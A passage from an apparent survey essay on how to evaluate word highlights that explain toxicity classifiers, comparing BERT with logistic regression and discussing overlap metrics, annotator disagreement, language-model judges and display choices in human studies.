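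Harmless comments make the problem worse. If people marked nothing in a comment, the recall formula divides by zero, so the measure needs a special rule. Xiang and colleagues follow the scoring of the Toxic Spans competition, in which, as Pavlopoulos and colleagues describe it, a system gets 1 for such a comment if it highlights nothing and 0 if it highlights anything. With the invented weights, "The tax form is online" has a toxicity probability of 0.23, so the model correctly calls it harmless. But the model also highlights "tax", which has a small positive weight, so the comment scores 0. Nearly every harmless comment contains some word like that. A program that never highlighted anything would score at least 0.5 on this test, four times logistic regression's score.

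These rules don't explain the whole gap. Logistic regression averaged 0.120 overall, so it averaged at most 0.24 on the toxic comments, even if it scored 0 on every harmless one. BERT must have averaged at least 0.57 on the toxic comments. Logistic regression's recall is also oddly low, at 0.195 overall and so at most 0.39 on the toxic comments. A method that highlights every word with a positive weight should catch most insults. Perhaps some words were lost when the researchers converted dictionary forms back into stretches of the original text. The low figure conflicts with their remark that logistic regression highlights more and has higher recall.

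A cut-off helps logistic regression a great deal. In *LISAC FSDM USMBA at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Benlahbib, Alami and Alami (2021) used LIME to score words by their effect on a logistic regression's prediction, and discarded those below a threshold. This system reached a span F1 of 0.589, while a BERT that they trained on the marked words reached 0.671. The competition's test posts were all toxic, so these scores aren't directly comparable with 0.120 and 0.784. The linear classifiers also had the test posts in their training data, labelled as toxic but without the marks. Still, the gap of 0.08 is a better guide than the gap of 0.66 to how far apart the two kinds of highlight are.

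Xiang and colleagues accept that the test handicaps logistic regression. They ran the human study partly because people marked the Toxic Spans data to show what is toxic, not to explain a model's decision. The human study fixes the number of words at three, which avoids the problem of the missing cut-off but not the difference in training.

### What BERT learned from the marked words

The annotators judged which words best explain a comment's toxicity, and BERT had been trained on marked words to do a very similar task. Logistic regression had not, so the study can't separate the effect of using a neural network from the effect of training on the marks.

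Testing two more models would have separated them. One is a BERT trained only on whole-post labels. Xiang and colleagues trained an ordinary BERT classifier that way but never showed its highlights to the annotators. They could also have used their own design without the part of the loss that uses the marks. The other is a linear model trained on the marked words, which would learn one fixed score per word from how often people mark it.

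Nobody seems to have asked annotators to compare BERT and logistic regression, but the competition gives an idea of how well they match human marks. In *GHOST at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Pluciński and Klimczak (2021) took a BERT trained on whole-post labels and scored the words in each post with SHAP, which estimates how much each word adds to the output on average across versions of the text with other words missing. This method scored 0.599. The winning team also built a lexicon, a list of words that occur often inside the marked spans and seldom outside them, which scored 0.650 even though it ignores context.

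| Span F1 on the competition's test posts | Trained on whole-post labels | Built from marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model or word list | 0.589 | 0.650 |
| BERT | 0.599 | 0.651 to 0.694 |

BERT did barely better than logistic regression when both were trained only on whole-post labels. Adding the marked words improved both kinds of system by about 0.05 or more. A word list built from the marked words beat a BERT model trained without them.

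The entries come from different teams, so small differences mean little. For example, Pluciński and Klimczak's first BERT was trained on Wikipedia comments, while the test posts came from Civil Comments. But Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) found the same order in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, where they ran all the methods themselves. A BERT trained on whole posts scored 0.576 with the best of four ways of extracting its important words, a lexicon built from the marks scored 0.598, and a BERT trained on the marks scored 0.644. So using a neural model helps by about 0.05 when both systems have the marks, and having the marks helps BERT by about 0.07.

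The marks don't always help so much. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022), a recurrent network trained on whole posts scored 0.577 using its attention weights, and a similar network trained on the marks scored only 0.589. Another 80,000 whole-post examples raised the first network's score to 0.588. BERT's attention weights worked much worse, scoring 0.491, compared with 0.597 for a BERT trained on the marks. A BERT trained only on whole posts might therefore have looked good or bad to the annotators in Xiang and colleagues' study, depending on how the researchers extracted its words.

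All these scores measure overlap with human marks, but a highlight can overlap well without being the one people prefer. *LEXPLAIN* (Ahia, Gonen and colleagues, 2023) provides direct evidence on preference. It compares two versions of one neural network, both of which highlight phrases. The researchers trained one version to give low-confidence predictions whenever a phrase containing a word from a toxicity lexicon is missing, so that its decisions depend more on such phrases. For "she is the biggest idiot on the planet", the ordinary version highlighted "on this planet" and the version with the lexicon highlighted "the biggest idiot".

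For each of two toxicity datasets, a different group of three computer science graduate students judged 50 tweets, and the majority choice counted. On one dataset, they preferred the version trained with the lexicon for 24% of the tweets and the ordinary version for 6%. On the other, the figures were 34% and 8%. The rest were ties, which the researchers split into "both satisfactory" and "both unsatisfactory". Excluding ties, the students preferred the lexicon version about 80% of the time, whereas BERT was preferred to logistic regression 69% of the time.

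This is close to the missing experiment, but the lexicon is a general list of words rather than a set of marks on particular comments, and the percentages are based on small counts of 12 tweets against 3 and 17 against 4. Still, both versions were neural, so that can't explain why people preferred one. Training a model on which words to highlight can evidently produce a lead as large as the one Xiang and colleagues found.

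The accuracy figures from Xiang and colleagues are consistent with this, since their ordinary BERT classifier, trained on whole posts, did slightly worse than logistic regression. BERT did better only with both the marks and the max pooling, and the reported models don't show how much each contributed.

### The case for the comparison as it stands

The comparison is arguably fair, because Xiang and colleagues set out to test a method that includes the marks used to train BERT. They claim in their abstract that its explanations are better than those from logistic regression "according to a human study", and that is what they found. A platform choosing between the two systems would want to know which one highlights better words for moderators, and it would have no reason to withhold training data from BERT that anyone can download.

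BERT's design also makes the marks easy to use, because the model scores every word anyway. A logistic regression on whole posts has no obvious way to use them. Someone could train a separate linear model on the marked words, but then the highlights and the verdict would come from different models, which gives up the main attraction of logistic regression.

The results on tweets give further support. Although BERT had trained on news-site comments rather than OLID, it won the same share of decided pairs there. If it had only memorised which words Civil Comments raters mark, its lead would probably have shrunk on another platform. BERT also classified the tweets fairly well, with a macro-F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for a support vector machine trained on OLID and 0.83 for a BERT fine-tuned on OLID.

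Schouten and colleagues also tested systems built from the Toxic Spans marks on HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab in which people had also marked words. The lexicon's score fell to 0.246, while BERT scored 0.427. When the systems were built from HateXplain and tested on Toxic Spans, the lexicon scored 0.136 and BERT 0.257. BERT therefore worked much better on a new platform than a word list built from the same marks, and this advantage does seem to come from the neural model. But existing lexicons of abusive words did better still, with the best scoring 0.474 on HateXplain and 0.461 on Toxic Spans without any training on either.

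The study gives good evidence that Xiang and colleagues' BERT produces more reasonable highlights than an ordinary logistic regression, at least for these two annotators. Their conclusion that the approach gives better explanations than "the widely-known interpretable models" goes a little further than this evidence, because they tested only one such model and trained it on less informative data. The annotators might still have preferred BERT to a linear model with access to the marks, since BERT keeps a lead in the automatic scores, but probably by a smaller margin.

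### Later studies of explanations for toxic text

No one seems to have directly repeated the comparison, with BERT or a newer language model. Researchers still ask people to judge explanations of abusive text, but they have mostly stopped including a linear model.

In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), five annotators judged a single neural model's highlights on 40 posts from HateXplain. The researchers deliberately mixed right and wrong labels with right and wrong highlights, so the annotators saw the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Xiang and colleagues' study, which used only toxic texts, would have benefited from a similar mix. In *HateXScore* (2026), three experts with moderation experience checked 600 explanations written by GPT-4o, half for hateful posts and half for non-hateful ones. Among other things, they assessed whether each explanation quoted relevant text and whether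 the quoted text influenced the prediction.

*RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026), which studies written explanations of implicit misogyny in Italian and English, has the most similar format. Two of its authors chose the explanation they found best overall, with the option to declare a tie or reject all the candidates as wrong. Their agreement about preferences was only 0.286 in Italian and 0.333 in English, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the 78% agreement that Xiang and colleagues report refers to preferences, it would be roughly 0.64 on that scale. Three highlighted words may be easier to compare than several paragraphs about an implicit insult.

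## What annotators are asked: choosing, rating or marking words themselves

Annotators can choose between two highlights (as they did for Xiang and colleagues), score one highlight at a time, or mark the words themselves. These tasks can lead to different conclusions about the same model, since annotators may prefer its highlight to a poor alternative and still rate it only 2 out of 5.

### Choosing between two highlights

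In a pairwise preference task, the annotator sees a comment with two highlights and picks the better one or neither, and the researchers record only that choice. Comparing the highlights directly picks up small differences. Suppose one model highlights "clueless" and "idiots" in the comment about taxing "clueless, irresponsible idiots", and another highlights "irresponsible" and "idiots". Someone who rated them on different days might give both 4 out of 5, but on seeing them side by side may notice that "clueless" is the harsher word and pick the highlight that includes it.

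But choosing between two models' highlights doesn't show how good the preferred one is, or how much better it is than the other. If one model highlights "the" and the other "tax", most people would pick "tax", and that counts as much as a choice between two excellent highlights. If every annotator slightly prefers one model's highlights, that model's win rate is 100%. So BERT's lead over logistic regression would look the same whether its highlights were excellent or just less bad.

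The result also depends on which model is used for comparison. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 128 papers that tested explanations on people. Many of them tested only whether people found a method explainable, or whether it beat a clearly worse baseline. Logistic regression is a stronger baseline than that, although BERT had the advantage of being trained on marked words. Comparing more models soon becomes expensive, because ten models make 45 pairs, and anyone who later builds another model has to recruit annotators again.

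People's choices can also depend on things that have little to do with the explanation. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which word length distorted how readers interpreted coloured text, and readers' existing beliefs affected which explanation method they preferred. In another experiment, people rated one decision aid as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other.

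### Rating one highlight at a time

Ratings can show that both models are bad, because each highlight gets its own score. For each of 40 HateXplain posts, the five annotators in *Disagreeing Rationales* saw the text with the model's chosen words in bold and the model's predicted label, then gave three scores from 1 to 5. They rated plausibility by whether they would have picked similar words to justify the label, faithfulness by whether the words reflected what had probably influenced the model, and complexity by whether the explanation was clear, concise and useful for spotting errors or biases.

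The annotators differed in age, gender and nationality, and the researchers describe agreement among them as low. The researchers don't give an agreement coefficient, but they publish the scores for one post with high agreement and one with low agreement.

| Post | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to moderate Muslims | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
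| Joke about girls in the Boy Scouts | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 |

One insult calls a moderate Muslim who doesn't oppose extremists "a worthless dog". The model highlighted "dog", "terrorist" and a slur for Muslims, but also "if", "do" and "who", and it missed "worthless". Four of the five annotators still rated the highlight 4 for plausibility. In a pairwise task, annotators would probably have preferred the same highlight with "worthless" in place of "who".

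The joke is that girls should join the Boy Scouts "so they can bring them sandwiches like real women". The model highlighted words including "joining", "bring", "real" and "women", but not "sandwiches". The insult relies on a stereotype, so none of these words is offensive on its own, and an annotator could reasonably find the highlight either fairly good or useless. The average plausibility score of 2.8 makes the highlight look mediocre, but only one annotator gave it a 3.

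Ratings may also be too generous, because annotators see the explanation before they have made up their own minds. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible an answer to a question was, from "impossible" to "very likely", after reading an argument for it, one against it, both or neither. The arguments, which language models wrote, swayed the ratings. Highlighted words are less persuasive than a written argument, so they may sway ratings less. Researchers could reduce the effect by asking annotators to judge the comment before showing them the highlight.

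### Rating what annotators can't see

The faithfulness scores have a more basic problem, which is that annotators had to guess how the model would behave. They had to say whether the prediction would probably change without the highlighted words, but they saw only the text, the words in bold and the label, not the model's output for the shortened post. The obvious way to guess is to consider which words seem hateful, which is much the same as judging plausibility.

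Schuff and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why even careful annotators can't judge faithfulness from what they are shown. They imagine replacing a system whose explanation is both plausible and faithful with one that reaches its decisions differently, while keeping the same explanation. The explanation is as plausible as before but no longer faithful. If the new system gives the same label, an annotator sees the same screen and has no reason to change the score.

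For the insult to moderate Muslims, four annotators rated faithfulness 5, although nobody rated plausibility above 4. Perhaps they thought the model had clearly reacted to these words, even if they would have picked slightly different ones. They may be right, but they were guessing, whereas researchers can check by deleting the words and running the model again, as *Disagreeing Rationales* also did in its automatic tests. The human faithfulness scores are better read as a measure of how convincing the highlight was.

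### Marking the words without seeing a highlight

Annotators can also mark the words themselves. Researchers treat these marks as a human rationale and score a model by how closely its highlighted words overlap with them. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers label posts as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them found a post hateful or offensive, two or three people then marked the words that justified the label. They marked about 5.5 words per post, and the average post in the collection has 23.4 words.

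Annotators who mark words themselves don't see a model's highlights, so the highlights can't sway them. Researchers can also reuse the marks for years, scoring each new model in minutes without recruiting anyone.

The drawback is that people mark what makes a post hateful, which may differ from what made the model call it hateful. BERT's highlight on "brown" in the harmless comment about a suspect would be very useful to a developer, because it reveals the model's mistake. But people would presumably mark nothing in that comment, so the highlight would score 0.

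In HateXplain, annotators had to mark words that justified the majority's label, so someone who considered a post normal might have had to mark the words that made it hateful. Mathew and colleagues tried to send each post back to the people who had labelled it, but this wasn't always possible, and some marks come from people who had never labelled the post.

### Measuring the overlap

Let $M$ be the set of words that the model highlights and $H$ the set that people marked. Token F1 and intersection-over-union (IoU) are

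$$\text{token F1} = \frac{2\,|M \cap H|}{|M| + |H|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}$$

Token F1 is calculated like span F1, but it counts words or pieces of words instead of characters, so a long word no longer counts more than a short one. IoU divides the number of words that both sides chose by the number that at least one side chose.

Suppose people marked "clueless" and "idiots" in the comment about taxes. The table's rows show what happens as the logistic regression with the invented weights highlights more words, starting with the word that has the largest weight.

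| Model's highlight | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| idiots, clueless | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| idiots, clueless, irresponsible | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| idiots, clueless, irresponsible, tax | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

For a single comment, IoU and token F1 always rank highlights in the same order, since token F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. The rankings can differ when researchers apply a threshold to IoU, as they usually do. Mathew and colleagues count a highlight as a match if its IoU is above 0.5, and calculate an F1 score, called IoU F1, from the matches. "Idiots" alone then gets no credit, while the three-word highlight gets full credit. The rule can be even stricter when researchers compare separate stretches of text. If "clueless, irresponsible idiots" counts as one stretch, it has an IoU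 of only 1/3 with either of the marked words and matches neither.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, uses the model's word scores instead of a fixed highlight. A program lowers the cut-off one word at a time, as in the table, and plots precision against recall. Here precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 1, so the area is 1. If people had marked "irresponsible" instead of "clueless", precision would be 1 at "idiots" and 2/3 at "irresponsible", and the usual method would average the two to get an area of 0.83.

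AUPRC would have penalized logistic regression less than Xiang and colleagues' test, in which the model highlighted every word with a positive weight. The small weight on "tax" doesn't lower AUPRC if "tax" ranks below the words that people marked. But a moderator sees highlighted words rather than a ranking, so a highlight on "tax" would look no more sensible even if the model's AUPRC were perfect.

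The choice of measure can change which model scores higher. Mathew and colleagues took the five words with the largest attention weights from BERT and from a recurrent network, neither trained on annotators' marks. BERT had the higher token F1 (0.497 against 0.369), and its attention weights gave a higher AUPRC (0.778 against 0.643), but the recurrent network had the higher IoU F1 (0.167 against 0.130). *Disagreeing Rationales* compared about ten versions of its models on HateXplain and found correlations of 0.78 between IoU F1 and token F1, 0.50 between token F1 and AUPRC, and 0.01 between IoU F1 and AUPRC.

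Always highlighting five words limits the token F1 score when people mark fewer. If people marked only two words, a five-word highlight that includes both scores 0.57.

### Counting only the model's false marks

In *Improving Moderation of Online Discussions via Interpretable Neural Models*, Švec, Pikuliak and colleagues (2018) measured the precision of their model's highlights but not the recall. They trained the model on comments from a major Slovak news site, and it works much like Carton and colleagues' model without the adversary. The researchers themselves marked the inappropriate words in 100 random comments, which gave about 3,600 word judgements.

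In *Modelling the appropriateness of text posts*, Švec reports a precision of 88.5% when the model highlighted 11.4% of the words. It highlighted about 410 words, or four per comment, and the researchers hadn't marked about 47 of them.

Švec and colleagues considered recall unimportant because one inappropriate passage is usually enough for a moderator to block a comment. This makes sense for a moderator in a hurry, but a user who wants to rewrite the comment needs to know about the other insults too, and precision doesn't measure whether the highlights missed them. Precision also favours short highlights. It rose as the model selected fewer words, and a program that highlighted only the most obvious swear word in each comment could score very well.

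The 88.5% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the 3,600 words the researchers marked. Highlighting words at random would score about 33% if they marked a third of the words, and about 10% if they marked a tenth. Their comparison with a saliency method is more informative. Their model was more precise and highlighted longer stretches, averaging 2.5 words instead of 1.5. The researchers don't report a second set of marks, so it's unclear how often another person would have agreed with them.

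### When people mark different words

Overlap scores use the human marks as the right answer, but people often mark different words. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement, where 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Disagreeing Rationales* gives an alpha of 0.49 for the marked words in HateXplain and 0.62 for HateBRXplain, a set of about 7,000 Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians. Part of the difference probably comes from the annotators and the task. Crowdworkers annotated HateXplain using three labels, while two experts annotated HateBRXplain and only had to decide whether each comment was offensive.

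For example, one HateXplain post calls supporters of immigration "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators labelled it hate speech and marked words such as "illegal", "islamic" and "progressives". Another labelled it offensive and was the only one to mark "idiot". Researchers often keep only the words that most annotators marked, which here would remove "idiot", the plainest insult in the post. A model would then lose points for highlighting it.

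Disagreement also limits how high any model can score. Suppose one person marks "clueless" and "idiots", and another marks "irresponsible" and "idiots". A model that copies either person exactly gets a token F1 of 1 against that person and 0.5 against the other, or 0.75 on average. The best possible average is 0.80, which requires highlighting all three words, though neither person did. A gap between 0.75 and 0.80 on such comments therefore doesn't show that one model's highlights are more reasonable.

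The average IoU between annotators is 0.35 in HateXplain (a token F1 of about 0.52) and 0.67 in HateBRXplain (about 0.80). A model with a token F1 of 0.5 against a single annotator is therefore doing about as well as another person would on HateXplain, but poorly on HateBRXplain.

Models can exceed these figures when researchers compare them with the majority's marks, which are more predictable than one person's. The best model in *Disagreeing Rationales* reached a token F1 of 0.68 on HateXplain. It may only have learned to predict what most crowdworkers mark, and readers might not notice further improvement.

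Labelling mistakes make the target even less reliable. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers checked 597 of the 1,922 HateXplain test posts, where a model's label differed from the official one. They found problems in 335, including posts labelled normal that contained derogatory language about a group. Because they checked only these disagreements, they would have missed any labelling errors that the model shared. A hateful post labelled normal has no marked words, so every word a model highlights in it counts as a mistake.

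Training annotators can raise agreement. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate speech dataset in three languages, researchers held extra guidance sessions and had the annotators mark the posts again, after which agreement rose. Higher agreement gives models a more consistent target, but annotators who have learned the same guidelines may agree with one another more than ordinary readers would. A high agreement score therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will find the marked words reasonable.

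### Whether overlap scores predict what people like

Many researchers measure plausibility by how much a model's highlights overlap with human marks, which doesn't require asking anyone whether the highlights look reasonable. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, lists IoU F1, token F1 and AUPRC as plausibility measures. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could confirm that only 128 (0.7%) had tested explanations with people. They didn't count comparisons with human marks as tests.

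The real share is probably higher, because the search looked in titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user test". It would miss a paper that mentions only "a human study", the phrase in Xiang and colleagues' abstract. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five involved users. Even so, most researchers evidently rely on something other than people's opinions of the explanations.

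Schuff and colleagues tested whether that is safe, using systems that answer questions from Wikipedia and select the sentences that support each answer. A public leaderboard scores the sentences by their overlap with human choices. The researchers tested ten systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones, which combined correct or random answers with correct, random or excessive explanations. For each system, five crowdworkers rated the answers and explanations on 25 questions.

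Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5, where 1 means both rank the systems in the same order. The leaderboard's main score, which combines the answer and the explanation, correlated moderately with people's ratings of how well the explanation showed where the answer came from. When the researchers grouped measures that tended to rise and fall together, people's ratings of the explanations fell into a different group from the main score.

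The correlations also weakened over time, from moderate to low and even negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. With only ten real systems, divided into overlapping 12-month periods, the decline could easily be due to chance. The worry still applies to toxicity models trained on marked words, which may learn annotators' habits without their highlights seeming more reasonable to readers.

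Noisy human ratings could explain some of the weak correlations, since only five people rated each system. But Schuff and colleagues also cite a study of written explanations in which the best automatic score had a correlation of only 0.39 with people's ratings, while ratings of clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. People's ratings were consistent enough that a better automatic score would have correlated more strongly with them.

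Nobody seems to have run a similar test on toxicity highlights. *Disagreeing Rationales* collected its ratings to compare them with automatic scores, but it doesn't report a correlation between the two. In Xiang and colleagues' study, BERT led on both overlap and preference, but a comparison of only two models is little evidence about whether people would prefer highlights with slightly more overlap.

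### Language models as judges

A language model could rate thousands of highlights far more cheaply than people can. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, tested this on ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Two programs extracted passages to explain why a classifier had predicted a human rights violation, and a legal expert separately marked passages in the same cases. Another expert then judged whether each of the 30 sets of passages supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred.

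The programs' passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases for one method and seven for the other, although the methods had scored well on some automatic tests of faithfulness. Many of the passages were broken fragments such as "stated that, based". Studies of toxicity highlights could also include a person's marks among the highlights, which showed here that the expert wasn't simply rejecting everything.

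Three language models answered the same questions as the expert. Their agreement with the expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, where 0 is chance. Llama 3.1 had the highest agreement, when judging whether the passages were enough, but with only 30 sets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71. Giving the models examples of the expert's judgements raised Gemma 2's agreement on this question from −0.03 to 0.20 but lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.40 to 0.30.

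Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, had GPT-4o, a Mistral model and people rate explanations of a program that identifies iris flowers, including some from LIME. The statements to rate included "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process", which is an odd statement to give a language model. They concluded that the language models could give useful ratings but weren't ready to replace people. Each flower has only four measurements, so the task is much simpler than explaining why a comment is toxic.

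These language models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones are much stronger and may well agree with people more often. They may also share some human weaknesses, since the written arguments in *Arguments that Alter Minds* swayed both people's and language models' ratings. To test this, researchers would need new human ratings and would have to decide whose to use. Five people rated the same highlight in the joke about sandwiches anywhere from 1 to 4, so no model could agree with all of them.

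## Choosing the comments, the display and the annotators

Researchers comparing two models' highlights have to decide which comments to show, how to colour the words and whom to ask. Any of these decisions can give one model an advantage, sometimes enough to change the winner.

### Toxic comments and false alarms

Xiang and colleagues showed their annotators no false alarms, and this omission could favour either model. Logistic regression may highlight "troll" in a harmless comment, while BERT can highlight something stranger, like the "nt" in "magnificient". Annotators might well prefer "troll" to "nt", since they can see why somebody would object to it.

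Choosing comments based on one model's mistakes can also bias the comparison. If researchers collect comments that BERT wrongly flagged, they test BERT on its errors, while logistic regression may not have flagged those comments. The fairest direct comparison uses comments that both models flagged, rightly or wrongly, because then each model's highlights explain its own decision to flag the comment. Carton and colleagues also took the model's errors into account when they sampled comments for their 2020 experiment.

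Xiang and colleagues could draw on 8,000 comments in their training and test data that few raters found toxic but that contained at least one of 62 words people often mark as toxic. A typical one is "Don't take the bait of the troll". A test full of such comments would favour a neural model, because logistic regression gives "troll" the same weight whether a comment insults a troll or warns people about one. Logistic regression would do better on comments like the one about "a liar", "a coward" and "the clown", where it detected insults that BERT missed.

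### Why easy insults produce ties

Both models highlight an obvious insult, so comments that contain just one tend to end in ties. This may be why the OLID tweets produced so many. Comments with implicit abuse also produce ties, because neither model highlights anything useful. The informative comments are mostly those in which several words could plausibly be highlighted or an insult depends on its context.

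Suppose annotators have no preference on 80% of easy comments and 20% of harder ones. Then 400 easy comments give only 80 decided pairs, while 400 harder ones give 320. The easy sample could miss a real preference, and readers might take its many ties to mean that the models are equally good overall, when they may only be equally good at finding obvious insults such as "idiot".

Researchers can avoid most ties by using only comments where the models highlight different words. This saves money, but the result then applies only to those comments. If the models differ on 30% of comments and people prefer BERT's highlights on 70% of those, they prefer BERT's on 21 of every 100 comments and logistic regression's on 9. A moderator would see no difference on the other 70. Reporting that people "prefer BERT 70% of the time" would be misleading without adding that the models differ on only 30% of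 comments.

### How many words to colour

Highlighting three words marks more than a third of the comment about taxing "clueless, irresponsible idiots" but only 3% of a 100-word comment. A threshold allows a model to highlight just one word, but the same threshold won't suit both models. BERT's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so almost any threshold in between selects the same words. Logistic regression's weights are more spread out, so a small change in the threshold can add or remove several words.

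Researchers can instead set the number of highlighted words separately for each text. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) reports that agreement between highlighting methods depends on this number, and proposes using the word scores to choose it. In the version from *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024), a word is highlighted if it scores higher than its neighbours and above the average for the text.

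With the invented weights for the comment about taxes, the eight words contribute 0.475 on average. "Idiots" (2.1) and "clueless" (1.2) pass both tests. "Tax" (0.3) scores higher than its neighbours but is below average, and "irresponsible" (0.4) fails both tests. With the max-pooling scores, which average about 0.27, "idiots" and "clueless" are again the only words that pass. But if the researchers used only the average as a cut-off, the max-pooling model would also highlight "irresponsible" (0.40) and logistic regression wouldn't, so the neural highlights would look more thorough only because of the rule.

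This method has its own bias against phrases. In "clueless idiots", the two words are neighbours, so it would select only "idiots". *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* acknowledges that picking isolated words may not match how people tend to group words.

Very short highlights may not tell people enough. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) hid most of the text in each of 100 film reviews and asked people to guess from the remaining words whether the review was positive. When a neural model chose 10% of the text, people guessed correctly 61% of the time, compared with 63% for randomly chosen words. Longer selections helped, but the gains levelled off at around 40% of the text. Moderators can read the whole comment, so they need much less from a highlight, but they might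 still prefer a model that highlights very little because it looks tidier, even if it leaves out information they need.

### How people read coloured words

Many displays use darker shades for more important words. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the shades as intended. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews, with randomly chosen shades of red on the words. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colour was their only information about this, so ideally nothing else would have affected their ratings.

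Colour had the largest effect on the ratings, but word length also mattered. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A German study with 25 people and a third study with real model scores also found that length had an effect. The word's position in the sentence had a significant effect only in the German study. In the first study, strongly positive or negative words also received higher ratings, which suggests that people were partly rating what they found important. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why it should matter.

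In a comparison of toxicity models, a model that picks "irresponsible" may seem more emphatic than one that picks "dumb", because longer words have a larger coloured area. Some participants also treated very pale words as if they had no colour. If logistic regression spreads its weight over many words, participants could overlook both its minor mistakes and how many relevant words it found. In the third study, showing the scores as bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length but not most of the other effects. Giving every selected word the same colour would be simpler in a pairwise test.

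A word's neighbours also affect how important it seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar study with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. With random colours, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured word outside the phrase tended to make its neighbour seem less important. The pattern was different with real model scores, so there is no simple way to correct for this effect.

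Annotators might prefer the phrases in Carton and colleagues' masks to logistic regression's separate words just because they like reading phrases. A fair comparison would use separate words for both models, or turn both models' words into phrases by the same rule.

### Showing which way each word points

Highlights can also show direction, with one colour for words that support a label and another for words that count against it. The best evidence that this helps comes from a different task, spotting fake hotel reviews. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used 800 genuine reviews and 800 written by people asked to imagine a stay. They trained a linear support vector machine on most of the reviews, and it classified 86.3% of the rest correctly. They highlighted the ten words in each review with the largest weights, positive or negative.

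In their second experiment, 480 people each judged 20 reviews with one of six levels of help, after a tutorial with written guidelines and ten worked examples. People with no further help were right about 60% of the time. Those who saw the ten words in shades of blue did no better (p = 0.67). Those who saw the same kind of highlight in red for "deceptive" and green for "genuine" were right about 70% of the time, a significant improvement over both other groups. Adding the model's prediction, the guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy did not improve people's accuracy significantly further.

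The difference makes sense in this task, because few readers would guess from a blue highlight that "Chicago" suggests a fake review. People who imagine a stay tend to name the city rather than specific places. Everyone had also taken the tutorial explaining the colours, so the improvement shouldn't be credited to the colours alone. Readers of toxic comments already know that "idiot" suggests toxicity, so they would probably gain less from signed colours, except on words like "not", or "gay" in a harmless comment.

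Signed colours can favour logistic regression, because its weights have signs and attention weights don't. Lai and colleagues ran into this problem when they later compared the linear model with BERT, because they could show BERT's attention only without signs. Researchers can avoid it by using a method that gives signs for both models, or by showing only words that push towards "toxic", but neither is possible with attention weights.

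### Judging the comment before seeing the highlight

A highlight may change what people think of the comment as well as the model. In *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?*, Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2024) asked 114 people to rate how much they agreed with the labels on 20 sentences, half labelled misogynistic and half racist. Participants rated each sentence on a 7-point scale, first without an explanation and then with one from a neural model. One group saw coloured words in the sentence, another saw a list of the words most relevant to the label across the training data, and a third saw both.

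None of the layouts changed the ratings significantly, and none had more influence than the others. One participant wrote that the explanations mostly "confirmed my thoughts". Another complained that the model hadn't highlighted the phrase "big lipped". Many sentences contained explicit abuse, so an explanation probably had little chance of changing anyone's mind.

The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, though. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues chose groups of 38 to detect a large difference, 0.84 standard deviations. With these groups, a simple comparison of two layouts would detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations only about 40% of the time. People who have just rated a sentence may also want to keep their second rating consistent with their first. To test for this, researchers could have some people rate the sentences only with highlights and others only without.

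When comparing highlights, it still makes sense to ask annotators whether the comment is toxic before showing them the highlights, so that the highlights don't sway their answers. Their answers also show whether they agree with the verdict whose reasons they are judging. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, let annotators choose their own labels before marking the words that supported those labels, partly because people are bad at explaining other people's choices.

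### Whom to ask

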